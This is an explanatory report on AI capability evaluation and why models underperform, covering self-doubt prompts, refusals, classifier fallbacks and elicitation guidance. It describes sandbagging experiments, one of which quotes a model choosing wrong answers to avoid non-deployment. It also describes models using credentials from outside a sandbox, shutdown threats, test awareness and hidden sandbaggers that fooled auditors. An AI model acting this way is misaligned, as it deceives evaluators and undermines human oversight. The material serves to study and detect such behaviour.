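Even a perfectly clean version of the test would not show that low confidence caused the eight failures. The models succeeded after an instruction that changed both their effort and their method but didn't raise their confidence. "Attempt everything" affects the share of problems attempted, and "check twice" affects the accuracy of the attempts. Checking helps with long multiplication whatever a model thinks of its ability.

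Four conditions would separate the effects of the two instructions: neither instruction, only the instruction to attempt everything, only the instruction to check, and both. If the models solved most of the eight problems when told only to attempt everything, they had failed by default mainly because they didn't try. If they solved most of them when told only to check, they had been careless. Either way, the evaluator would have measured an elicitation gap. Linking that gap to self-assessment would require another condition that raised the models' confidence without changing the instructions.

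If Miller's result holds up, an evaluator who skipped problems because the models' stated confidence was under 1% would have missed 12 that the models could solve.

### When stopping is right

Pushing a model to continue also has drawbacks. Some tasks are impossible, and an agent that keeps working on one wastes its budget or does damage. In Barkan and colleagues' tests, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident on tasks they went on to fail, which suggests that such agents more often persist too long than give up too soon.

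Most tests reveal little about either error. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that research on abstention has mainly used single questions, and that benchmarks for agents rarely reward stopping. It introduces a benchmark of legitimate tasks on which an agent should stop because continuing would be infeasible, unjustified on the available information, or harmful. The reason to stop is present before the agent acts in some tasks and appears only during the work in others. The stakes range from misleading information to irreversible actions.

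A slight change to the inputs would make each of these tasks appropriate to carry out. An evaluator can therefore test for pessimism and stubbornness together by giving an agent both versions of each task and recording how often it stops on the version it could complete and how often it continues with the version it should leave alone. Suppose an agent stops on 20 of 100 feasible tasks and on 70 of 100 infeasible ones. After an instruction never to give up, it stops on 2 and 10. The instruction has removed 18 premature stops but added 60 cases in which the agent continues when it shouldn't. An ordinary benchmark, made up only of feasible tasks, would measure only the drop in premature stops.

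Failing to stop can have serious consequences when a model can only finish a task by breaking a rule. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks could rank Mythos 5, the oldest of the three, highest because it was the least likely to stop.

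## Whether telling a model it is able or unable changes its results

An evaluator who suspects that a model gave up too soon could tell it that the task is within its ability. Telling it the opposite would show whether doubt can lower a score. Researchers have tried both, along with praise, criticism, offers of money and invented identities. These experiments are easy to run because they only add a sentence or two to a prompt, but those sentences rarely change only the model's belief about its ability.

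### Encouragement

The best-known early test is EmotionPrompt, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. It adds one of 11 short texts to the end of a prompt. Some, such as "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence," draw on Bandura's idea of self-efficacy. The researchers tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple language tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

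Both figures appear to come from the best of the 11 texts. On Instruction Induction, with human-written prompts and no worked examples, the models averaged 51.65% with no added text, 51.98% across all 11 texts, and 55.24% with the best text. The 115% matches the mean of two best-text gains on BIG-Bench, 17% with human-written prompts and 213% with machine-written ones. The larger gain was a rise from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and human experts score 100.

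Picking the best of 11 results raises the score even if none of the texts has any effect. If rerunning the same prompt shifts a score by about two points (one standard deviation), the best of 11 ineffective texts will score about 3.2 points above their average, close to the 3.3-point gap here. To avoid this, an evaluator can choose the text on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. Averaging across all 11 texts also avoids the problem. That average rose for three of the models and fell for the other three, including GPT-4, whose average fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

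Some of the texts also changed how the model was supposed to work. One included an instruction to give a confidence score with the answer, and another included a suggestion that the answer might be worth rechecking.

In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared six encouraging prompts with six provocative and six critical ones, matched by theme. In one set, the encouraging prompt said that a correct answer would be much appreciated, the provocative one was "Show me the right answer", and the critical one threatened anger at further mistakes. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The second row is recalculated from the published scores.

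| Model | Original prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5, without the object-tracking task | 61.1% | 63.3% | 60.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

Critical prompts raised the averages too, and in Llama 2 they helped as much as encouragement. That is hard to explain if the prompts worked by raising the model's confidence. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to rate its self-efficacy after each prompt. The ratings stayed high after encouragement but fluctuated after criticism and provocation. The critical prompt that lowered the rating most was also one of the worst for accuracy, which is consistent with belief affecting performance, but this is one prompt out of 18.

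Much of GPT-3.5's gain came from a single task, tracking seven objects as people swap them. All three kinds of prompt raised its score on that task, from 20.4% to between 33% and 41%. Llama 2 scored 2.4% without the added prompts, far below the 14% expected from guessing among seven options, so it must often have failed to give an answer the scoring accepted. With the prompts it scored between 12% and 15%, which is about chance. For Llama 2 at least, the prompts probably helped it produce a valid answer but did little to improve its tracking of the objects.

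More recent tests of emotional wording have found small effects. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that encouragement written by people raised accuracy by 2.2% on questions from SycophancyEval, an Anthropic test, and encouragement written by a language model raised it by 0.6%. Text expressing insecurity changed accuracy by less than 0.1%. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, fear, anger or another emotion before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy mostly changed little in all three open models they tested, especially on maths and medical questions. Those sentences don't mention the model's ability, so they provide a comparison for prompts that do.

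### Discouragement

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested a more direct claim of inability. They told five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that a task was "likely too difficult for you", that their effort would make no real difference and that there was no point in trying hard. The test covered 1,305 small tasks, such as explaining code and counting to a billion. Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 7 on qualities such as completeness, effort and creativity.

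The discouraging prompt reduced the effort score, the overall score and response length in all five models. When the models could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided a task with this prompt. Prompts meant to motivate the models raised their self-reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work.

This is the clearest evidence here that discouragement can make a model do worse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doubt about ability. The prompt also told the models not to try hard, and a model that followed that instruction would do less work even if it rated itself able to succeed. A prompt that called the task meaningless had much the same effect. The overall score also includes ratings for effort, creativity and attention to detail, so a short, plain answer could lose points even if it was correct.

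A cleaner test would tell the model only that the task is too difficult, and would use tasks with checkable answers. Wu and colleagues came closer with one-sentence prompts that described the model as incapable without telling it to stop trying.

### Identities that imply low ability

A prompt can also imply low ability by assigning the model an identity. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 identities and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and medicine. The identities covered race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and none should have affected the answers. One of the three persona instructions was "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona."

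When ChatGPT-3.5 took the role of a physically disabled person, its accuracy was on average more than 35% lower, in relative terms, than when it took the role of "a human". Some of its replies included the claim that such a person could not do maths. When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical reasoning, the same model answered that it does not. Its general statements about ability were therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in the role.

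Refusals to answer made up 58% of the errors for this identity. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 questions right as "a human". A 35% relative drop would leave 39 right answers and 61 errors, about 35 of them refusals. The model would then have attempted about 65 questions and still got 60% of them right. On these figures, refusals alone would explain the whole drop, as long as the refused questions were of average difficulty.

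Declining to answer doesn't explain the drops for other identities. It made up less than 11% of errors for those based on politics, race or gender. Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of identities on questions that the model answered in both roles. The accuracy gaps shrank where declining had been common but didn't disappear. On college maths, the model was 39% less accurate, in relative terms, as a Donald Trump supporter than as a Barack Obama supporter. That is a striking example from one of 24 sets of questions, and the comparison used one instruction and one run. Still, it suggests that an assigned identity can make the model's answers less accurate, in addition to making it decline more often.

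Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse did little to reduce the gaps. Adding relevant expertise to the identity helped much more, such as using "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. GPT-4-Turbo was the least affected of the four models, with significant drops for 42% of identities, compared with 80% for the main version of ChatGPT-3.5.

### Models told to be weak students

If implying that a model has low ability generally lowered its scores, telling it to act as a weak student should lower them even more reliably. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, while studying whether models can judge how hard an exam question is for people. They had 21 models answer 4,183 questions from medical, English and US college admission exams, once without a role and once each as a weak, average and strong student. Each cell below gives accuracy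 without a role, then as a weak student.

| Model | Medical licensing | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% → 93.9% | 95.8% → 95.7% | 97.6% → 97.8% | 92.4% → 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% → 96.6% | 93.3% → 91.9% | 96.4% → 95.9% | 91.4% → 91.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.8% → 86.2% | 63.2% → 62.8% | 66.0% → 66.7% | 72.7% → 75.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.5% → 72.0% | 45.9% → 42.8% | 46.9% → 47.7% | 26.7% → 26.4% |

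Across 21 models and four exams, the weak-student role lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Scores rose in 35 of the 84 comparisons, and the change in either direction was smaller than one point in 57 of the 84. The largest drop was 5.5 points, by Llama 2 13B on the medical exam.

Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, under the name ChatGPT-3.5, although the version may differ. In their tests, an identity with no bearing on academic skill lowered its accuracy by more than a third, while Li, Chen and colleagues' instruction to be a weak student barely lowered it. The age of the model therefore can't be the whole explanation. The wording may matter more, since Gupta and colleagues insisted that the model stay true to the role, while Li, Chen and colleagues gave little description of the weak student. A weak student would also still answer exam questions, but ChatGPT-3.5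 treated some of Gupta and colleagues' identities as a reason not to answer.

Giving a model an identity can also change its results for reasons unrelated to the ability that identity implies. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that telling a model it was an expert usually helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details about the persona lowered some scores by almost 30 percentage points. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites another study, PRISM, in which expert identities lowered performance on tasks that required recalling knowledge. If a model simply performed as well as its prompt implied, calling it an expert should not have made it worse at recalling facts.

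### Imitating the competence in the prompt

The usual explanation for such effects is that a language model imitates the competence its prompt implies. The standard example is Codex, an OpenAI model trained to write code. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2021 that Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained bugs, even though nobody had told it that it was bad at programming.

If this explanation is right, a model can score low without judging itself incapable. It may have predicted what a careless programmer would write next without estimating its own ability. The score would still understate the model's capability, but the remedy would be to clean up the prompt, and reassuring the model might do nothing.

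Gupta and colleagues' historian example fits the explanation, because adding a sign of expertise recovered much of the lost accuracy. The weak-student results count against it, at least for statements about ability. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' tendency to give correct answers overrides the role. Developers train chat models to answer well even when a user writes badly, which may weaken how closely they match the quality of the prompt. Codex, which was trained to continue code, had no such training.

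Buggy code also gives the model a sample of poor work, which the claim "you are a weak student" does not. A coding agent whose context is full of its own failed attempts is more like Codex in this respect, so the weak-student results, which come from single exam questions, are weak evidence about how it would behave. An evaluator could test this by giving a current agent two copies of a half-finished program, one clean and one with small bugs in parts that the remaining work doesn't use. If the agent wrote worse new code in the buggy copy, imitation would be a likely cause, because the existing bugs could not have broken the new code.

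### Why the results conflict

Chance alone can produce effects as large as those many of these studies report. If a model is right about 70% of the time, an evaluator needs about 8,200 independent answers for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-percentage-point change. Using the same questions for both prompts can lower that number. Repeating a small set of questions many times measures the effect on those questions precisely, but it doesn't show that the prompt would have the same effect on others.

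The experiments also differed in what they changed besides the claim about ability. An encouraging sentence makes the prompt longer and may add an instruction, such as a request to check the answer. Miller's long multiplication test had the same problem. A comparison sentence of the same length that doesn't mention ability would control for the added length, but not for an added instruction.

The way a test is scored can also affect the result. Under critical prompts, Chen and colleagues sometimes saw GPT-3.5 analyse a hard problem without giving a final answer. Criticism could therefore lower the model's score on a test that counts only right answers, even if its reasoning were no worse. The same prompt might have no measurable effect on a test that forces a choice between options.

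### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

For recent reasoning models, the evidence suggests small effects on short questions with checkable answers. Six of the models Li, Chen and colleagues tested were reasoning models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The weak-student role lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, and none lost more than one point on average across the four exams.

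*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people. The researchers varied whether the prompt offered money for correct answers and whether it told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither made a detectable difference. Offering a model money is not the same as telling it that it is able, but the result counts against the idea that such models hold back effort until given a reason to try.

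Each model did each task 20 times, giving 3,680 answers per prompt across all the models. That is enough to detect an average change of roughly three points, but a change of several points in one model could easily have gone unnoticed. The models were already right at least 90% of the time on four tasks, such as adding three numbers, so a prompt could hardly have improved those results. The hardest tasks left plenty of room for improvement, with average scores of 25% on small Sudoku puzzles and 27% on counting zeros in a grid. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, which limited how much extra effort a model could have made.

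In Nahum and colleagues' tests of older models, threatening a loss of money raised effort and overall scores more than promising a reward did in four of five models. Those tests scored open-ended responses for quality, while Belotti and colleagues accepted only exact answers. Prompts may therefore affect the length or polish of a response more than whether it is correct.

None of these experiments tested a 2026 reasoning model that was told a long task was beyond its ability and could decide when to stop. A false belief could lower scores most in that setting, because the agent can stop with most of its budget unused. An evaluator could run the same coding tasks with one of three added sentences: one saying the model can do the task, one saying it probably can't, or one stating a neutral fact of similar length. The evaluator could then check the logs to see whether the agent stopped sooner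 or made fewer tool calls, and resume the stopped runs to see how many of the tasks it could have finished.

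## Telling low self-assessment apart from refusal and deliberate underperformance

Telling a model that it can do a task will raise its score only if self-doubt was lowering it. Suppose a chemistry test asks a model how much chlorine gas a reaction will produce, and the model replies that it can't work this out. It may be able to do the calculation but believe that it can't. It may be refusing to help make a toxic gas and giving inability as its reason. Or it may know the answer and hide it because it expects its developer to restrict a model that is too good at chemistry. The evaluator records a zero in all three cases, and also when the model really can't do the calculation.

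Reassurance might help a model that rates its own ability low, but it is unlikely to help one that objects to the task. Deliberate underperformance is a bigger problem, because the evaluator can't trust the model's other low scores either.

### Changing the topic

An evaluator can test for unwillingness by changing the subject of a task while keeping the required skill the same. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* post did this with its questions about drawing a cat and a bomb, and some of its examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku are more closely matched. The model listed GitHub projects on the "maggot lifecycle" but said it couldn't search for "maggots chowing down". It also listed projects about robins singing but not about robins fighting. It had no access to GitHub in any of these cases, so the change of subject should not have changed its estimate of its own ability.

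Another pair fits less well. Haiku listed projects about nutritional supplements that make people stronger, but said it couldn't search for magic potions that do the same. Magic potions aren't unpleasant, so the model may simply not have remembered any such projects. These hand-picked examples show that the topic can affect whether a model claims an ability, but they don't show how often this happens or how much it lowers scores on a real test.

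The post also describes these denials as unfaithful explanations, in which the reason the model gives is not what caused its response. An evaluator who finds "I can't" in a log should therefore check further before counting it as a low self-assessment.

Replacing a harmful topic with a harmless one is hardest in tests of dangerous abilities, because the harmless version may not test the same skill. A yield calculation can use a harmless reaction instead of one involving chlorine, but making a harmless substitute for a nerve agent may require different chemistry. Developers can instead test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic warns that even these versions often behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

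### Evidence of deliberate underperformance

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) credits Teun van der Weij and colleagues with the first formal definition of sandbagging, in 2024. Van der Weij's team used prompts and training to make models do badly on chosen tests without lowering their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of the prompts, which ordered the model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model obeyed, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. Because the model was following an order, the result shows that a model can underperform selectively, but not that it tends to.

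Later that year, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research replaced the order with an incentive. They gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that its developer would not deploy it if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also underperformed when the prompt gave it no goal. Tice and colleagues describe this as the model trying to be helpful, as it had learned to be in training.

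Tice and colleagues adapted that version for Mistral Large, an open model, using 30 school maths problems. The prompt encouraged the model to do its best. While looking through files for each problem, the model came across a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% of the problems right. In one wrong answer, it reasoned, "I will provide an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range."

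As a control, the researchers reversed the note, so that doing badly would prevent deployment. Their published figures imply that the model then scored at most 93%, so reversing the incentive raised its score by up to about 26 points. Low self-assessment can't easily explain that gap, because neither note contained anything about the model's skill at maths. But the researchers had inserted the command that opened the note, so the model read it every time. The model may also have treated the note as a hint about what the developer wanted, in which case it was obeying rather than protecting itself.

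These experiments all planted an instruction or an incentive, so they don't show how often a released model sandbags on an ordinary capability test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) judged that current models would probably leave detectable signs of sandbagging unless someone had trained them not to, but they gave no strong assurance of this.

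### Survival threats and forced answers

*The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested 11 models with prompts that threatened them, for example with shutdown or replacement. Such threats to a model's survival would seem to give it a strong reason to scheme. The 291 tasks measured whether a model could recognise an unanswerable question, ask about an ambiguous one, or find an error in a draft solution. Another model then checked the responses for signs of scheming, such as self-preservation or an answer that didn't match the reasoning.

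The study found scheming in fewer than 2.5% of the responses it could judge. Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, with 7 of 319. The judge could read only one of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces and none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so the study provides almost no evidence about scheming in those two models.

Plain errors were much more common, but a threat by itself changed each model's accuracy by less than three percentage points. Accuracy fell by 12 to 30 points in eight models when the prompt also forbade the right response, for example by telling the model not to refuse or not to claim that a solution contained errors. When a harmless message replaced the threat and these instructions stayed, the same models lost 5 to 27 points. Kumar looked for scheming only in responses without these instructions, so the low rate of scheming and the large number of errors come from different conditions.

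The threat did change the results when combined with the instructions, but not always in the same direction. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 9 points with the harmless message and 30 with the threat, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 27 with the harmless message and 16 with the threat.

The models may have made these errors because they followed the prompt, which ruled out declining, the only right response to an unanswerable question. This explanation is simpler than Kumar's, which is that the models' ability to judge what they know collapsed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones rose by about one point.

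An evaluator can measure how much declining lowers a model's score by requiring it to answer every question. If the test includes unanswerable questions, declining those is correct, so the requirement will turn correct responses into errors and hide any gain on the answerable questions. The evaluator should score the two kinds of question separately.

### Refusals from outside the model

Software around a model can also block a task before it reaches the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate programs that screened prompts for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its apps sent flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic's programming interface for outside developers did not make this switch by default.

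*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated independent testing. Through the programming interface, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, which the tester could count as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts automatically, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. A tester who read only the answers could mistake those from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, for Fable 5's.

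The way refusals were scored greatly affected the results of some tests. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, ran Fable 5 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

Those two scores also limit how weak Fable 5 could have been on the questions it did answer. Opus 4.8 supplied 37.62 points, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.62% of the questions. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38%, and its accuracy on them was at least

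55.56/62.38 = 0.89, or 89%.

The low score came almost entirely from the blocked questions, which Fable 5 never saw. The score is therefore not evidence that the model doubted its ability or was unwilling to answer. Reassuring it would have made no difference.

The effect was small where the classifiers rarely intervened. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's general index from 75.14% to 74.92%. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the classifiers diverted work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, but the difficulty of the diverted tasks may explain some of that difference.

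Refusals did not cause every missing result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, but gave only selected partners access to it. Fable 5.2, a later version, still falls back to Opus 4.8 on some cybersecurity requests, according to the blogger thezvi. Evaluators without access to an unfiltered version should publish the share of blocked tasks and compare models on the remaining tasks.

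### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a way to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, without relying on the model's self-reports. They added random noise to a model's weights, the learned values that determine its output, and tested it again. The noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. If the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the skill, so the score can rise.

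The researchers tried 100 strengths of noise with five sets of random numbers, and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise/score without noise.

The table gives some of the results. The DeepSeek model was password-locked, meaning it had been trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password.

| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
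|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school maths | Missing password | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Incentive in a note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Two noisy versions of Mistral Large got all 30 problems right, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the developer's note. The correct answers are stronger evidence of hidden ability than a suspicious comment would be, because they show that the model could solve the problems.

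The ratio can mislead. It uses the best of about 500 noisy versions, so it will often be above 1 by luck. Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 1.14 on school maths when performing normally, close to its 1.18 on hazardous knowledge when underperforming. A model prompted to answer wrongly can also score below chance. If noise then made it guess at random among four options, its score could rise from 5% to 25%, a ratio of 5, without revealing any knowledge. The evaluator should check that the best score is well above chance and repeat the test on new questions.

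Later results were weaker. Taylor and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate a smaller Llama model on some or all of their tests. Noise gave an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where these models underperformed, compared with 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent. Models prompted to underperform showed a much larger effect, with ratios typically around 2. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method can't distinguish sandbagging from ordinary poor elicitation.

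The effect of noise on a model that underestimates itself is even less clear, since neither study included one. Noise might disrupt a habit of declining just as it might disrupt concealment. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma declined questions by adding a particular direction to its activations, and random noise could sometimes have a similar effect. A higher score after noise would therefore show that the model had unused ability, but not why it hadn't used it.

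Adding noise also requires access to the weights, and the many repeated runs it needs take a lot of compute on long tasks. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that some models can detect disturbances to their internal processing. That study disturbed activations rather than weights, but a model that detected noise in its weights could infer that it was being tested.

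### What each cause predicts

The table below shows what should happen to the score if an evaluator makes one change at a time. If the model lacks the ability, none of the changes should raise the score beyond a few lucky guesses.

| Change | The model underestimates itself | The model is unwilling | The model hides its ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward high scores instead of low ones | Little change | Little change if it objects to the task itself | Score rises |
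| Use a harmless topic that needs the same skill | Little change | Score rises | Score rises if it was hiding only dangerous skills |
| Tell the model truthfully that the task is feasible | Score rises if the model accepts this | Little change, or a new reason for refusing | Little change |
| Require an answer | Score rises if it had been declining | It still refuses or gives a poor answer | It gives wrong answers that look plausible |
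| Add noise to the weights | Unclear | Unclear | Score sometimes rises |

Researchers have tested only some of these predictions. The Mistral Large experiment supports the one about incentives, and the drawings and searches support the one about topics. There is much less evidence for the one about reassurance, because most encouraging prompts also change the instructions.

In the chlorine example, the evaluator could first replace chlorine with carbon dioxide and keep the arithmetic the same. If the model then answers correctly, it can do the arithmetic, and low self-assessment of that skill doesn't explain the chlorine failure. That failure was either refusal or deliberate underperformance, and reversing a stated incentive might distinguish the two. If the model also responds that it can't do the carbon dioxide question, the evaluator could tell it that the question contains all the information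 it needs. A correct answer would then suggest low self-assessment, although the reminder might also have corrected a misreading of the question. The evaluator needs many such pairs because a model's answers vary from run to run.

A model can also fail for more than one reason. It might be both unsure of its chemistry and reluctant to discuss chlorine. If either is enough to stop it from attempting a question, reassuring it or changing the topic would do little alone, but doing both would raise its score. Evaluators can detect this by also testing the two changes together.

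### When an honest model looks deceptive

Taylor and colleagues tested how well evaluators could find concealed sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had up to 160 person-hours to identify those two. The second team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception, but classified only one model correctly.

The evaluators missed a model called Cedar, which imitated the answers of a much smaller model, including its mistakes. They wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Encouraging or instructive prompts didn't expose it, because it improved less with them than some honest models did. Honest models also sometimes improved after seemingly irrelevant prompts, so a gain from a new prompt was not a reliable sign of concealment.

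The evaluators also accused all three honest models of deliberately underperforming. One of these, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The evaluators expected more from a model of its apparent size and found its ordinary failures suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged another honest model's score of 49.9% as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to 50%.

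An evaluator who overestimates a model may also mistake a real limit for the effect of low self-assessment, especially if the model's response includes "I can't". The evaluator has to see the model succeed before concluding that it had the ability.

Probes did somewhat better. Probes trained to recognise deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives. When the evaluators could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. The game was a hard test because one team had designed the models to fool the other. Its results illustrate what sandbagging could look like but don't measure how often it happens. The evaluators may also have overstated their suspicions, because the rules required at least 90% confidence before a sandbagging model counted as caught.

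### When the model recognises the test

Most of these diagnostics assume that the model responds to the change the evaluator made, but a model that recognises a test may respond to being tested instead. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this model, released in September 2025, showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of cases, much more often than earlier models. It sometimes told the evaluator so or refused to answer.

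Anthropic then weakened the internal signals that appeared to represent that a situation was fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases its behaviour got worse. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that recognising a test made it pay more attention to its ethical principles. These tests measured conduct rather than capability, so they don't show that recognising a test lowers scores on maths or coding. But a model that becomes more careful when it recognises a test might also decline more questions about chlorine.

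Someone reading the logs will miss some of this. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the models were aware of being evaluated and graded at significant rates, and that they did not always say so.

Changing a question's topic can be less informative than it looks if the model recognises safety tests. A question about carbon dioxide looks less like a safety test than one about chlorine, so the score might rise because the model no longer treats the question as a test. Reversing an incentive may fail for a related reason. A model that finds a note about deployment next to a maths problem may treat both versions of the note as part of a test and ignore them. The evaluator would then see no difference and wrongly rule out sandbagging.

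Suspicion of being tested was also a plausible reason for Fable 5.2's early stops in the Goodhart Labs arithmetic test. To check for it, an evaluator can add the same truthful sentence about testing to every version of a task, which reduces differences in how test-like the versions seem. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also weaken the signals of test recognition and rerun the capability test. If the score rises, and an equally strong but unrelated change doesn't have the same effect, recognition was probably lowering the score.

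## Drawing out ability with prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Working out why a model scored low takes many controlled comparisons. If an evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do, it is more direct to remove the likely causes of a low score one by one and see how far the score rises. The order matters because if the evaluator urges a model to use a browser before checking that the browser works, the reply "I can't open web pages" may be true.

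In 2024 METR, a research group that tests how well AI models work on their own, wrote a detailed guide to this process. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers who follow it choose a baseline, run a pilot, fix glaring failures and report which changes helped and which didn't.

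The newest guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It builds on a US draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) opened for comment. The new guidance mostly covers tests that software can grade, and leaves many questions about agents to other guides.

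### Tools and instructions

The evaluator should start by calling every tool once and checking the output. METR's minimum setup includes a command line whose output the model can see, room to reason, and a way to handle tasks too long for the context window. The prompt also has to describe the tools correctly. METR's list of bugs includes prompts that give the wrong syntax for a tool and scaffolds that cut off the end of the task instructions.

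Hosting companies sometimes serve a compressed version of a model, or one with a shorter context window, which can make a capable model look weak. To catch this, the International Network recommends comparing results on a few trial tasks with the developer's published scores.

Next, the evaluator tells the model which tools it has. This removes false denials, such as METR's example of a model that says it can't do research because language models have no internet access. If the model has a working browser, that self-assessment is wrong and lowers its score. One line in the prompt may correct it, as may have happened with ChatGPT and its C compiler. An evaluator who fixes the browser and mentions it in the prompt at the same time won't know which change raised the score.

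The evaluator can then tell the model that the task is feasible, if someone has checked. METR describes models that expect tasks to fall within a certain range of difficulty. When a task seems too hard, they conclude that the instructions contain a mistake or a file is missing. A sentence such as "A programmer has solved this task with the same files and tools" removes that reason for stopping. It gives the model a relevant fact, unlike the encouraging prompts tested earlier, which had small and mixed effects.

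### Keeping the model at work

An evaluator can require an answer on a test of single questions, but a test of an agent needs a rule for what happens when the agent stops. AISI's *ReAct Agent* documents the rule used in Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it calls a special tool named "submit". If it writes a message without calling a tool, Inspect prompts it to go on to the next step, or to submit if it has finished.

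An evaluator can also switch the submit tool off. By default, the run then ends as soon as the model stops calling tools. If a model writes "I don't think this bug can be fixed" and calls no tools, its run is over, whereas with the submit tool on it would get another turn. The same model could therefore score differently under the two settings.

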